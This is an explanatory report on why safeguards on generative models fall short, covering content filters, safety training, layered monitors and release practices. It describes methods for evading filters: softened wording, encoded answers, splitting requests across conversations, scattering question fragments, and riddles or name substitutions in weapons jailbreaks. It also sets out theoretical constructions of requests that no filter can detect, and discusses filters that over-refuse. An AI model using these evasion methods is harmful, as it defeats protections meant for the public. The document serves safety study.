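# Limits of Technical Safeguards in Generative Models, and the Role of Documentation and Release Practices

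## What are the safeguards on a generative model, and why might they not be enough?

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of examples and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. The same ability can produce a picture of an astronaut on a horse or a convincing fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop a model from producing or enabling harm. They rely mostly on content filters and safety training. A content filter is a separate classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Safety training is further training that teaches the model itself to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Neither prevents all harm, and critics have argued since at least 2022 that developers should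 also document their models and safeguards, and control who gets access and when.

### The release of Stable Diffusion

An early and well-studied case is Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture within seconds on a consumer graphics card. The company Stability AI gave researchers controlled access on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public 12 days later, on 22 August. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reports that just over a thousand researchers had access. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also mentions more than 10,000 beta testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day.

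From that day anyone could download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI's DALL·E, the best-known rival at the time, was hosted. A hosting provider can place a content filter between the user and the model and keep it there. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of an open-weight model can trivially disable such a filter.

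Stability AI included a filter in the public version of its model. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a "Safety Classifier" that removes outputs that "may not be desired by the model user". It is on by default, and its parameters "can be readily adjusted". That wording presents the filter as a convenience for the person making the picture, and the filter offers little protection to anyone else who appears in the picture.

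The announcement left out what the filter looked for. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed this from the published code within two months. The filter runs each finished image through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then compares the image's list with 17 stored lists, one for each forbidden concept, and blacks out the image if any is too close. Three more stored concepts make the filter stricter whenever an image resembles them. The developers had published all 20 concepts as numbers, without the words behind them, and no document explained the scheme.

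All 17 forbidden concepts concerned nudity or sexual content, and the three special ones stood for depictions of children. The special concepts only tightened the check for sexual content, so the filter ignored violence and gore even in pictures of children. It also placed no limit on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited for DALL·E at the time. The filter blocked some harmless images too. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Fifteen images are too few to measure the disparity, but nobody had designed the filter to treat one politician differently from another, and without documentation nobody was likely to notice.

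Rando and colleagues also reconstructed the timing and found that the filter was added to the research release only three days before the public release. Researchers with early access therefore had no filter to examine for most of the controlled stage, so Stability AI could have learned very little about the safeguard from that stage.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the filter's list of concepts to spare users from reading explicit terms, and they conceded that the filter was far from perfect. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor on Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the model, proposed telling users that the concepts were hidden to make reverse-engineering less likely. That reason conflicts with an old principle of computer security, cited in the study, that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret.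 The secret lasted less than two months. A plain list of the concepts was already in a repository belonging to LAION, the group that supplied the training data, but nothing linked to it, and it named five special concepts where the software used three. With the list hidden, someone building a drawing app for children, for example, had no way to learn that violence would need a separate filter.

Rando and colleagues recommend that developers document their safeguards openly and publish a regularly updated list of known weaknesses, as the software industry does for vulnerabilities. They also recommend having a security policy and a contact for people who find flaws, releasing new models in stages, and removing sensitive material from the training data, which they call "likely much more effective" than any filter on outputs. Their experiments show that one filter had large holes and that secrecy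 hid them, but they didn't test any of the recommendations, which are drawn by analogy from computer security. How much these measures would help with generative models depends on what the existing safeguards miss, and on whether documentation and staged releases lead anyone to act differently.

### Where each safeguard acts

Stability AI has since moved some way in the recommended direction. According to its *Stable Safety*, the company now removes unsafe images from the training data of the versions it develops alone, filters both prompts and outputs in its hosted services, and may warn or suspend users who break its rules. These measures act at different stages, and each stage has its own weaknesses.

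The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such a model. They first collect and clean a vast set of examples. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights whenever its output is wrong. This produces a base model with broad abilities and no tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. Finally, the developer combines the model with an interface, filters and other software to make a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

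The earliest safeguard is the selection of training data. If a developer removes sexual images before pre-training, the model has much less to draw on when asked to produce one. This method suits harms that depend on recognisable material. It does little to prevent a fake picture of a politician taking a bribe, because a face, an office and an envelope are all ordinary images that a useful model needs. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a similar problem in science, where the same knowledge of pathogens serves both vaccine research and weapons, and a model can combine harmless pieces into something dangerous. Sorting data on the scale of the internet is also expensive and prone to error.

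Safety training is part of post-training. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward the answers preferred by people or by another AI system applying a written set of principles. This changes the model's tendencies but leaves most of its capabilities intact. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the training. Pushing the training harder also leads to over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

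Content filters are separate from the model. An input filter checks the user's text and any uploaded files, and it can block a request before the system spends computing power on it. An output filter checks what the model produced, which may be more or less harmful than the request suggested. Some filters are small classifiers built for the purpose, while others are large language models instructed to judge text or images against a policy.

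A filter's performance is measured by its recall and its false-positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, so a filter that stops 90 of 100 harmful images has a recall of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones on most services, even a low false-positive rate affects many people. At 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would turn away 10,000 of them. A filter gives each item a score and blocks whatever passes a threshold, so a stricter threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Stable Diffusion's special concepts made the threshold stricter for images that resembled children.

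Providers can monitor accounts over time to catch patterns that no single request reveals. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes the usual sequence: a provider flags a user whose requests its filters repeatedly block, then warns the user, temporarily reduces their access or bans them. These steps are based on the acceptable use policy, a developer's rules on what a model may not be used for. Monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat, and it works only for hosted models, because the developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to watch.

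### One image request, layer by layer

OpenAI's image generator combines these safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI used classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data. Suppose a user then uploads a photograph of a real politician and asks for a version in which he accepts an envelope of cash. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and if it finds a violation, the request goes no further. If the request passes, a second model, trained to reason about text and images together, checks the wording and the uploaded photograph before the image model draws anything. The second model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

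OpenAI adds two marks of origin to a picture that passes every check: a standard record in the file's metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The marks may help others recognise the picture as AI-made, but they don't prevent misuse. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards. For biological risks, which the system card covers in most detail, automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing misuse, and the company suspends the account in some cases.

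OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, gives a more detailed breakdown. The company wrote prompts designed to provoke forbidden images and generated 3,112 pictures, disregarding any blocking by the checks. An automated grader judged that 685 of them violated policy. The check on prompts would have caught 529 of these (77.2%), and the check on images 598 (87.3%). Together, they would have caught 658 (96.1%), and the other 27 would have reached the user.

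The same tests covered a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image and has been trained to turn harmful requests into safe images.

| ChatGPT Images 2.0, adversarial prompts | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
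| Violating images missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Safety training cut the share of violating images by more than two thirds, but the filters then missed a larger share of the violations that remained. Perhaps the training had removed the blatant cases, which the filters would have caught anyway, but OpenAI does not break down the misses in a way that would confirm this. The end result hardly changed, with violations that got past the filters making up about 0.9% of all images in standard mode and about 0.8% in thinking mode. This gain is smaller than the combined strengths of the separate layers would suggest.

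For version 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of the adversarial prompts led to an unsafe image in one variant of the model and 1.41% in the other, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. Version 2.0 had scored about 0.9% in April, so the rate evidently depends on the test as well as the product, and comparing rates across the two documents would be misleading. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they are more useful for estimating the risk from a persistent user. Someone who tried a hundred similar prompts could expect about one to succeed, unless account monitoring intervened first.

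Neither document reports what share of harmless requests the checks block. A filter that blocked everything would have 100% recall, so readers cannot judge from recall alone how well OpenAI has balanced blocking harmful requests with allowing harmless ones.

### Documents and release decisions

Outsiders can raise these points about ChatGPT Images because OpenAI published the figures. A model card is a structured document that mainly describes the model itself, including its intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. A system card is normally longer and covers a deployed system, including the model, its safeguards and its risk tests. Companies usually issue a system card with a major release.

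A model card may lack basic information about a safeguard. The research group CompVis, which took part in developing Stable Diffusion, uploaded the weights of the image filter on the day of the public release. The upload history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022) shows that a model card was added only on 25 November, after the study by Rando and colleagues had appeared. In CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the entries for training data and testing data both read "More information needed", and the card does not list the forbidden concepts.

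Access controls limit who can exploit a weakness before the developer has found it. In a staged release, a developer gives more users access to a model, or releases more capable versions, in steps with a review between them. The Frontier Model Forum outlines a release that starts with a few closely monitored partners, then expands to verified business customers, researchers and finally the public. Stable Diffusion was also released in steps, but over only 12 days, which left little time for a review.

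A restricted release gives access only to selected or verified users, and the developer never has to widen it. It can also be more permissive than the public release. For example, a developer might let verified medical researchers use a version that discusses pathogens more freely. Both kinds of restricted release depend on the developer being able to withhold the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies.

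How much caution a release deserves depends partly on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. People could fake photographs long before Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, so a fair judgement of the model should consider how much easier, cheaper or more convincing it made the forgeries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when developers assess marginal risk one release at a time, small increases can add up to a large one, because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

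## Why do content filters miss harmful requests, even in layers?

A content filter gives each item a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold, but filters compute that score in different ways. Stable Diffusion's filter compared images with stored concepts. Most text filters in use are language models fine-tuned on examples labelled safe or unsafe, and the score is roughly the probability of the label "unsafe". Systems that take both images and text use a shared representation of the two. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) explains that one network turns the image into vectors, a further layer maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words, and a filter can read the data at any stage from the raw image to the finished reply.

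Some newer filters read a written policy and reason about whether an item breaks it. The operator can change what such a filter blocks by editing the policy, but the reasoning is slow and often wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the larger model judged each text under several policies at once. It got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 52.2% for the company's internal version. OpenAI adds that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. To save computing power, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which items its internal version examines, so an item they pass over never reaches the more accurate model.

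### The price of a lower threshold

A stricter threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about the same lethal dose in the same words, and a filter that uses only those words must give both requests the same score. Developers often choose the false-positive rate they can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and accept the resulting recall.

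The value of this tradeoff depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 55% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 55 harmful requests and misses 45. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000. About one in 183 blocked requests is harmful, so a single block is very weak evidence that a user means harm.

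Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 5%. The provider would catch 25 more harmful requests and turn away about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 1,600 for each additional harmful request caught. That might be justified to keep someone from making a nerve agent, but it would be absurd if the harmful requests were for insulting limericks.

Outsiders often cannot examine this trade-off. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that some commercial interfaces return a verdict without the score behind it. Without the scores, a researcher cannot tell how many more harmful items a different threshold would have caught.

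Some false alarms occur because filters judge only the request. Li and Zhan point out that a model may respond to a harmful request by refusing, warning about the law, or actually helping, and a filter on requests blocks all of these alike. It also blocks harmless questions that sound alarming. They propose a filter that uses the model's internal state as it generates a reply to predict whether the reply will be harmful. Their argument also implies that recall overstates a filter's usefulness when it counts blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway.

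### Recall on the requests that a model answers

Karne (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to produce versions of each at three levels of explicitness: indirect, direct and blunt. Two AI judges checked that the rewritten versions kept the same aim and amount of detail, and two human annotators confirmed this on a sample.

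Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form, 71 in their direct form and 340 in their indirect form. There were 344 requests that went unanswered when blunt but were answered when worded more softly. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344, which suggests that most of the softer versions were not simply milder questions.

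The study covered seven filters. Four used the text of the request, and three used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the request. Two of these three were probes, small classifiers trained on activations. Karne set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary, harmless requests. The table shows each filter's results on the indirect versions, and how many of the 344 requests got past it in a form that the model answered.

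| Filter | Reads | Recall, requests the model refused | Recall, requests the model answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
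| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every filter did worse on the requests that the model answered than on the rest. The gap is very large for Llama Guard 3 but small for gpt-oss-safeguard, where chance could nearly account for it, so the paper's title fits some filters much better than others. On the direct versions of the requests, gpt-oss-safeguard also has a wide gap, 78% against 39%. The absolute figures are more worrying than the gaps, because even the best of the seven filters missed 45% of the indirect requests that the model answered, the same miss rate as in the worked example above.

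AUROC, a popular summary statistic, hides the problem. It is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the indirect requests, the seven filters reached between 0.70 and 0.96. But a filter can rank items well on average and still score many harmful ones below any threshold that a busy service could tolerate. When Karne allowed the text filters a false-positive rate of 10%, they still let through more than a third of the 344. With that false-positive rate, the service in the worked example would turn away 100,000 harmless requests.

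Karne split the requests into eight kinds of harm to check whether the gap between answered and refused requests arose because the model answers mild requests and the filters rightly flag severe ones. With the text filters taken together, the gap remained in every kind, though a few individual filters showed none in one kind or another. The figures for the 344 requests are less open to this objection because each request is compared with itself.

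Karne attributes these misses to both the model and the filters treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. As the wording softened, the activations that distinguish harmful from harmless requests weakened in both the model and the filter Qwen3Guard. Karne then gave Qwen3Guard indirect requests that the model answers and added the average difference between an indirect and a blunt request to the filter's activations. The text did not change, but the share that the filter flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference computed entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the filter was responding largely to bluntness itself. Karne tried this on only one filter and regards the result as consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

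Training might correct a filter that is misled by wording. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Training on the requests in their original wording raised recall on indirect, answered requests from 24% to 42%. Training on all three versions of each request raised it to 98%, but the filter also flagged 16% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly, up from under 1%. All the indirectly worded requests in its training data had been labeled "unsafe". Adding harmless requests at the same three levels reduced those false alarms to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%.

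The retrained filter also flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as questions about killing a computer process, up from 0.4% before. Further adjustments reduced this to 4.8% but lowered recall on requests that use persuasion. Karne also tried to reduce false positives by adding 1,350 harmless but alarming-sounding requests, taken from a test set for over-refusal, to the training on original wordings. Recall on the indirect, answered requests then fell sharply, to 4%, because the added requests were themselves indirect and the filter learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

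Karne repeated the main test with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered even more of the indirect requests (482). The best text filter missed 195 of the 470 requests that this model answered only when they were put in a softer form. Every request was a single message in English. All seven filters judged the request before the model replied, so the study does not show how many of the harmful answers a good output filter would have stopped.

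### What theory rules out

Better training closed much of the gap that Karne measured, but some theoretical work suggests that no amount of training would close the rest, at least for certain kinds of filter.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter on requests can work. Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights while filtering. Both conditions are realistic. A filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of how to control the filter itself.

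The proof hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking one by means of a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and bases the key on

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times. More computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut.

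Suppose $n = 5 \times 7 = 35$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The slow route squares 2 ten times modulo 35 and gives 16. The sender can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, with its remainder on division by $(5-1) \times (7-1) = 24$, which is 16. Computing $2^{16} \bmod 35$ then takes only four squarings and also gives 16. However large $t$ becomes, the sender's exponent stays below 24, while everyone else's work grows with $t$.

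The sender encrypts the harmful request with the key and must then disguise the result as ordinary text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing at random among likely next words. Ball and colleagues use the encrypted message to determine those choices. The resulting text reads like any innocent request because telling the encrypted message from random digits takes about as long as solving the puzzle. The model that receives the text works backwards to the choices, takes the time to solve the puzzle, recovers the harmful request and carries it out. A filter with much less time cannot detect anything unusual in the text.

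A related theorem about outputs describes a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem requires that the harm become apparent only through its effects in the world. Ball and colleagues give the example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients.

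These theorems show that such models can exist, not that any model in use behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't reconstruct the random choices behind a user's message and search them for puzzles; someone would have to build or train it to do so. The proofs also depend on the unproved assumption that time-lock puzzles are secure. To defend the theorems' relevance, the researchers cite a weakness in Ethereum, a system for automated contracts, that seemed equally artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. The example is a good reason not to dismiss odd constructions, but it doesn't show how often a real filter will fail. The theorems do remove the hope of a guarantee from a filter that uses little computation and sits outside the model, but they don't cover filters that read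 the model's internals.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a user can tell a model to encode its answer in a way the user knows how to reverse. If the model can follow any such instruction, any harmless-looking output might be a harmful one in code. To be consistent, a filter that judges outputs by their meaning and doesn't know which codes the user knows would have to permit everything or nothing. The argument holds only if the model can apply complicated codes without error. Glukhov and colleagues grant that the language models of 2023 often made mistakes in such tasks, but note that a model connected to a tool for running programs could meet this condition.

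They also argue that a user can get around filters without codes, by requesting the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. For instance, much of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions with everyday uses, such as encrypting a file. Each part is acceptable by any sensible standard, so a filter that judges one output at a time has nothing to block. Forbidding the parts would also rule out a good deal of ordinary programming.

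Splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts works only if the user knows how the parts fit together or can learn it from the model. This limits the danger somewhat, since a person who could already draw up the plan gains less from having a model fill it in. But even a filter that classified each output perfectly would miss such a request, and better training cannot change that. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring. A careful attacker could still evade monitoring by spreading the requests over several accounts.

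### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Neither theoretical paper measured how much work it takes to defeat a well-made filter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has paid people to find out. Its filters have the narrow purpose of stopping universal jailbreaks from extracting information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for nearly all harmful questions in a field. Someone without expertise who wanted to build a weapon would need answers to many questions and could not easily check them, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use.

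Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. They used a language model to generate example requests and answers for each entry, then created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the result, one to check the request and one to check the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the score passes the threshold.

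Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part actively, and the company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. They had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product.

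Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers, who spent thousands of hours on the task, tested only the earlier version. The paper's summary gives their results alongside the later version's low over-blocking, and is easy to misread as describing one system.

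People later broke through a practical system of this design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report 13 serious vulnerabilities from 695,000 attempts. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

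The successful methods resemble those Glukhov and colleagues had described. Some attackers scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or substitute innocent names for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the question. These disguises also make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. An attacker may get past the filter but receive a poor answer, though the difference between the two scores suggests that better disguises are possible.

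Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the question, which makes riddles and substitutions much easier to recognise. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair. To reduce this, they added a first stage that uses less compute, examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

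The first stage of the final system is a probe on the protected model's activations. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate language model. In training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which weights the probe's score and a separate classifier's score about equally.

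| Anthropic's system | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found / attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute, using about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and it refuses one request in 2,000. The gain in protection is less certain, because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four, but they turned up one. This suggests an improvement, but the difference could easily be due to luck. The fall in refusals is also smaller in the paper's table than in its summary. Cunningham and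 colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they ran the earlier design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop must come from something other than the new architecture.

No attacker in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. None found one for the two-stage system either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. However, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 adds that, for some models and kinds of request, experts now take longer to find them.

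Anthropic's results are still the best evidence against pessimism about filters, because they show that a filter can use little compute, go almost unnoticed by ordinary users, and take skilled people days to defeat. It is doubtful how far these results carry over to other harms. Few people ask a chatbot anything close to weapons chemistry, so a filter for that subject can be strict without bothering many users, although Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions. A filter for harassment or fraud has to separate harmful requests from everyday conversation that closely resembles them. Karne's filters had to cover that whole range of harms, which may explain part of the difference in results, and nobody has yet run Karne's test on Anthropic's system.

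### When layers multiply protection

Providers usually run several filters, expecting one to catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third independent filter with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%. If the filters miss exactly the same requests, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

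Real filters fall in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that judge the same input. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of harmful items, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two filters that each miss 10%, this comes to $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A moderate correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%. The second filter still cuts the misses by more than half, but 4.6 times as many harmful requests get through as the simple multiplication promised.

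In OpenAI's April tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the two checks' misses were fairly close to independent. In standard mode, 27 of the 685 violating images got past both checks. If the misses had been independent, each check's miss rate implies that about 20 would have. One check works mainly from the words and the other from the picture, so it makes sense that they would miss different images.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same pattern with filters that check the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as changing files or databases. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that a filter should block. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Yang then paired a judge with a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the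 text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the pair missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts.

A provider that picks its layers by their individual scores may therefore pick badly. When Yang extended the rules with a set written for cloud computing, the rules alone missed a fifth fewer actions. But the extension added nothing when the rules were combined with any three of the study's four judges, because those judges already caught every new case. A major limitation of Yang's results is that nobody in the study was trying to evade the filters. An attacker who knows the fixed rules can write something that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from a field they were not written for.

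Karne's seven filters often missed the same harmful requests, and stacking them helped little. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than they would if their misses were independent. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single filter, but much of that gain came from flagging more requests overall, including harmless ones. Two filters that each have a 1% false alarm rate can have a combined rate of almost 2% if their false alarms rarely overlap, and this pair's rate was 1.8%. At the same 1.8% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. With all seven filters stacked and their combined false alarm rate held to 1%, 184 requests got through, more than with the best filter alone.

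Cunningham and colleagues got better results by combining a probe with a separate classifier, whose scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The disagreement with Karne may be smaller than it seems. Anthropic's probe reads the whole exchange, including the answer, whereas Karne's probes read only the request and so repeated the model's mistake about soft wording.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested what happens when someone attacks the layers. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model from 2023, and used an automated attack to search for prompts that would defeat each safeguard separately. They then checked whether the same harmful requests got through each time. One strong safeguard, a separate classifier, blocked nearly everything. Among the remaining safeguards, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

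The safeguards' failures are correlated partly because some harmful requests are easier to get out of the model than others. As a control, the researchers ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguards. The runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62 between two runs, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than measurement noise. Adjusting for how easy each request was removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards, but only 34% on a better protected model. The safeguards therefore do not fail independently, but the experiment cannot show that any two fail together because of how they work. An earlier version of the paper said that they failed on the same inputs. The revision corrects this, because each safeguard had faced prompts designed specifically to defeat it.

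The most important test for a provider is an attack on the whole system. The attack succeeded on 65% of requests against the best of the six safeguards other than the strong classifier. Based on their separate results, combining the six should have reduced this to 47%, but it only fell to 57%. The strong classifier let through only 3% on its own, and adding the other six made no measurable difference. But it let through 19% against a second attack method, in which another AI model kept rewriting the prompts.

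Combining safeguards also caused refusals that none of them produced alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The full set refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had accepted on its own. This happened because some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the others evaluate. The full set answered two of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen because they sound risky.

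## Why does safety training leave gaps?

When the filters let a harmful request through, the model can still refuse it if its safety training has worked.

At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures a model's tendency to refuse by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill this request". Safety training should make that sum large for harmful requests and leave it small for all others.

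### How a model learns to refuse

Training usually starts with example answers. People write or select good replies to a range of requests, including refusals of harmful requests, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those replies more probable.

Preference comparisons come next. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a judge, either a person or another AI system applying a written list of principles, picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score called the reward. The main model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If refusals of harmful requests score well, the model refuses more often. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, adjusts the model from the comparisons without a separate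 reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists both methods among the main approaches.

Developers also limit how far the model can move from its starting point, because a model that pursues reward without restraint may drift into odd text that happens to score well. They do this by subtracting a penalty for departing from the original probabilities. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, the ideal result of training is

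$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

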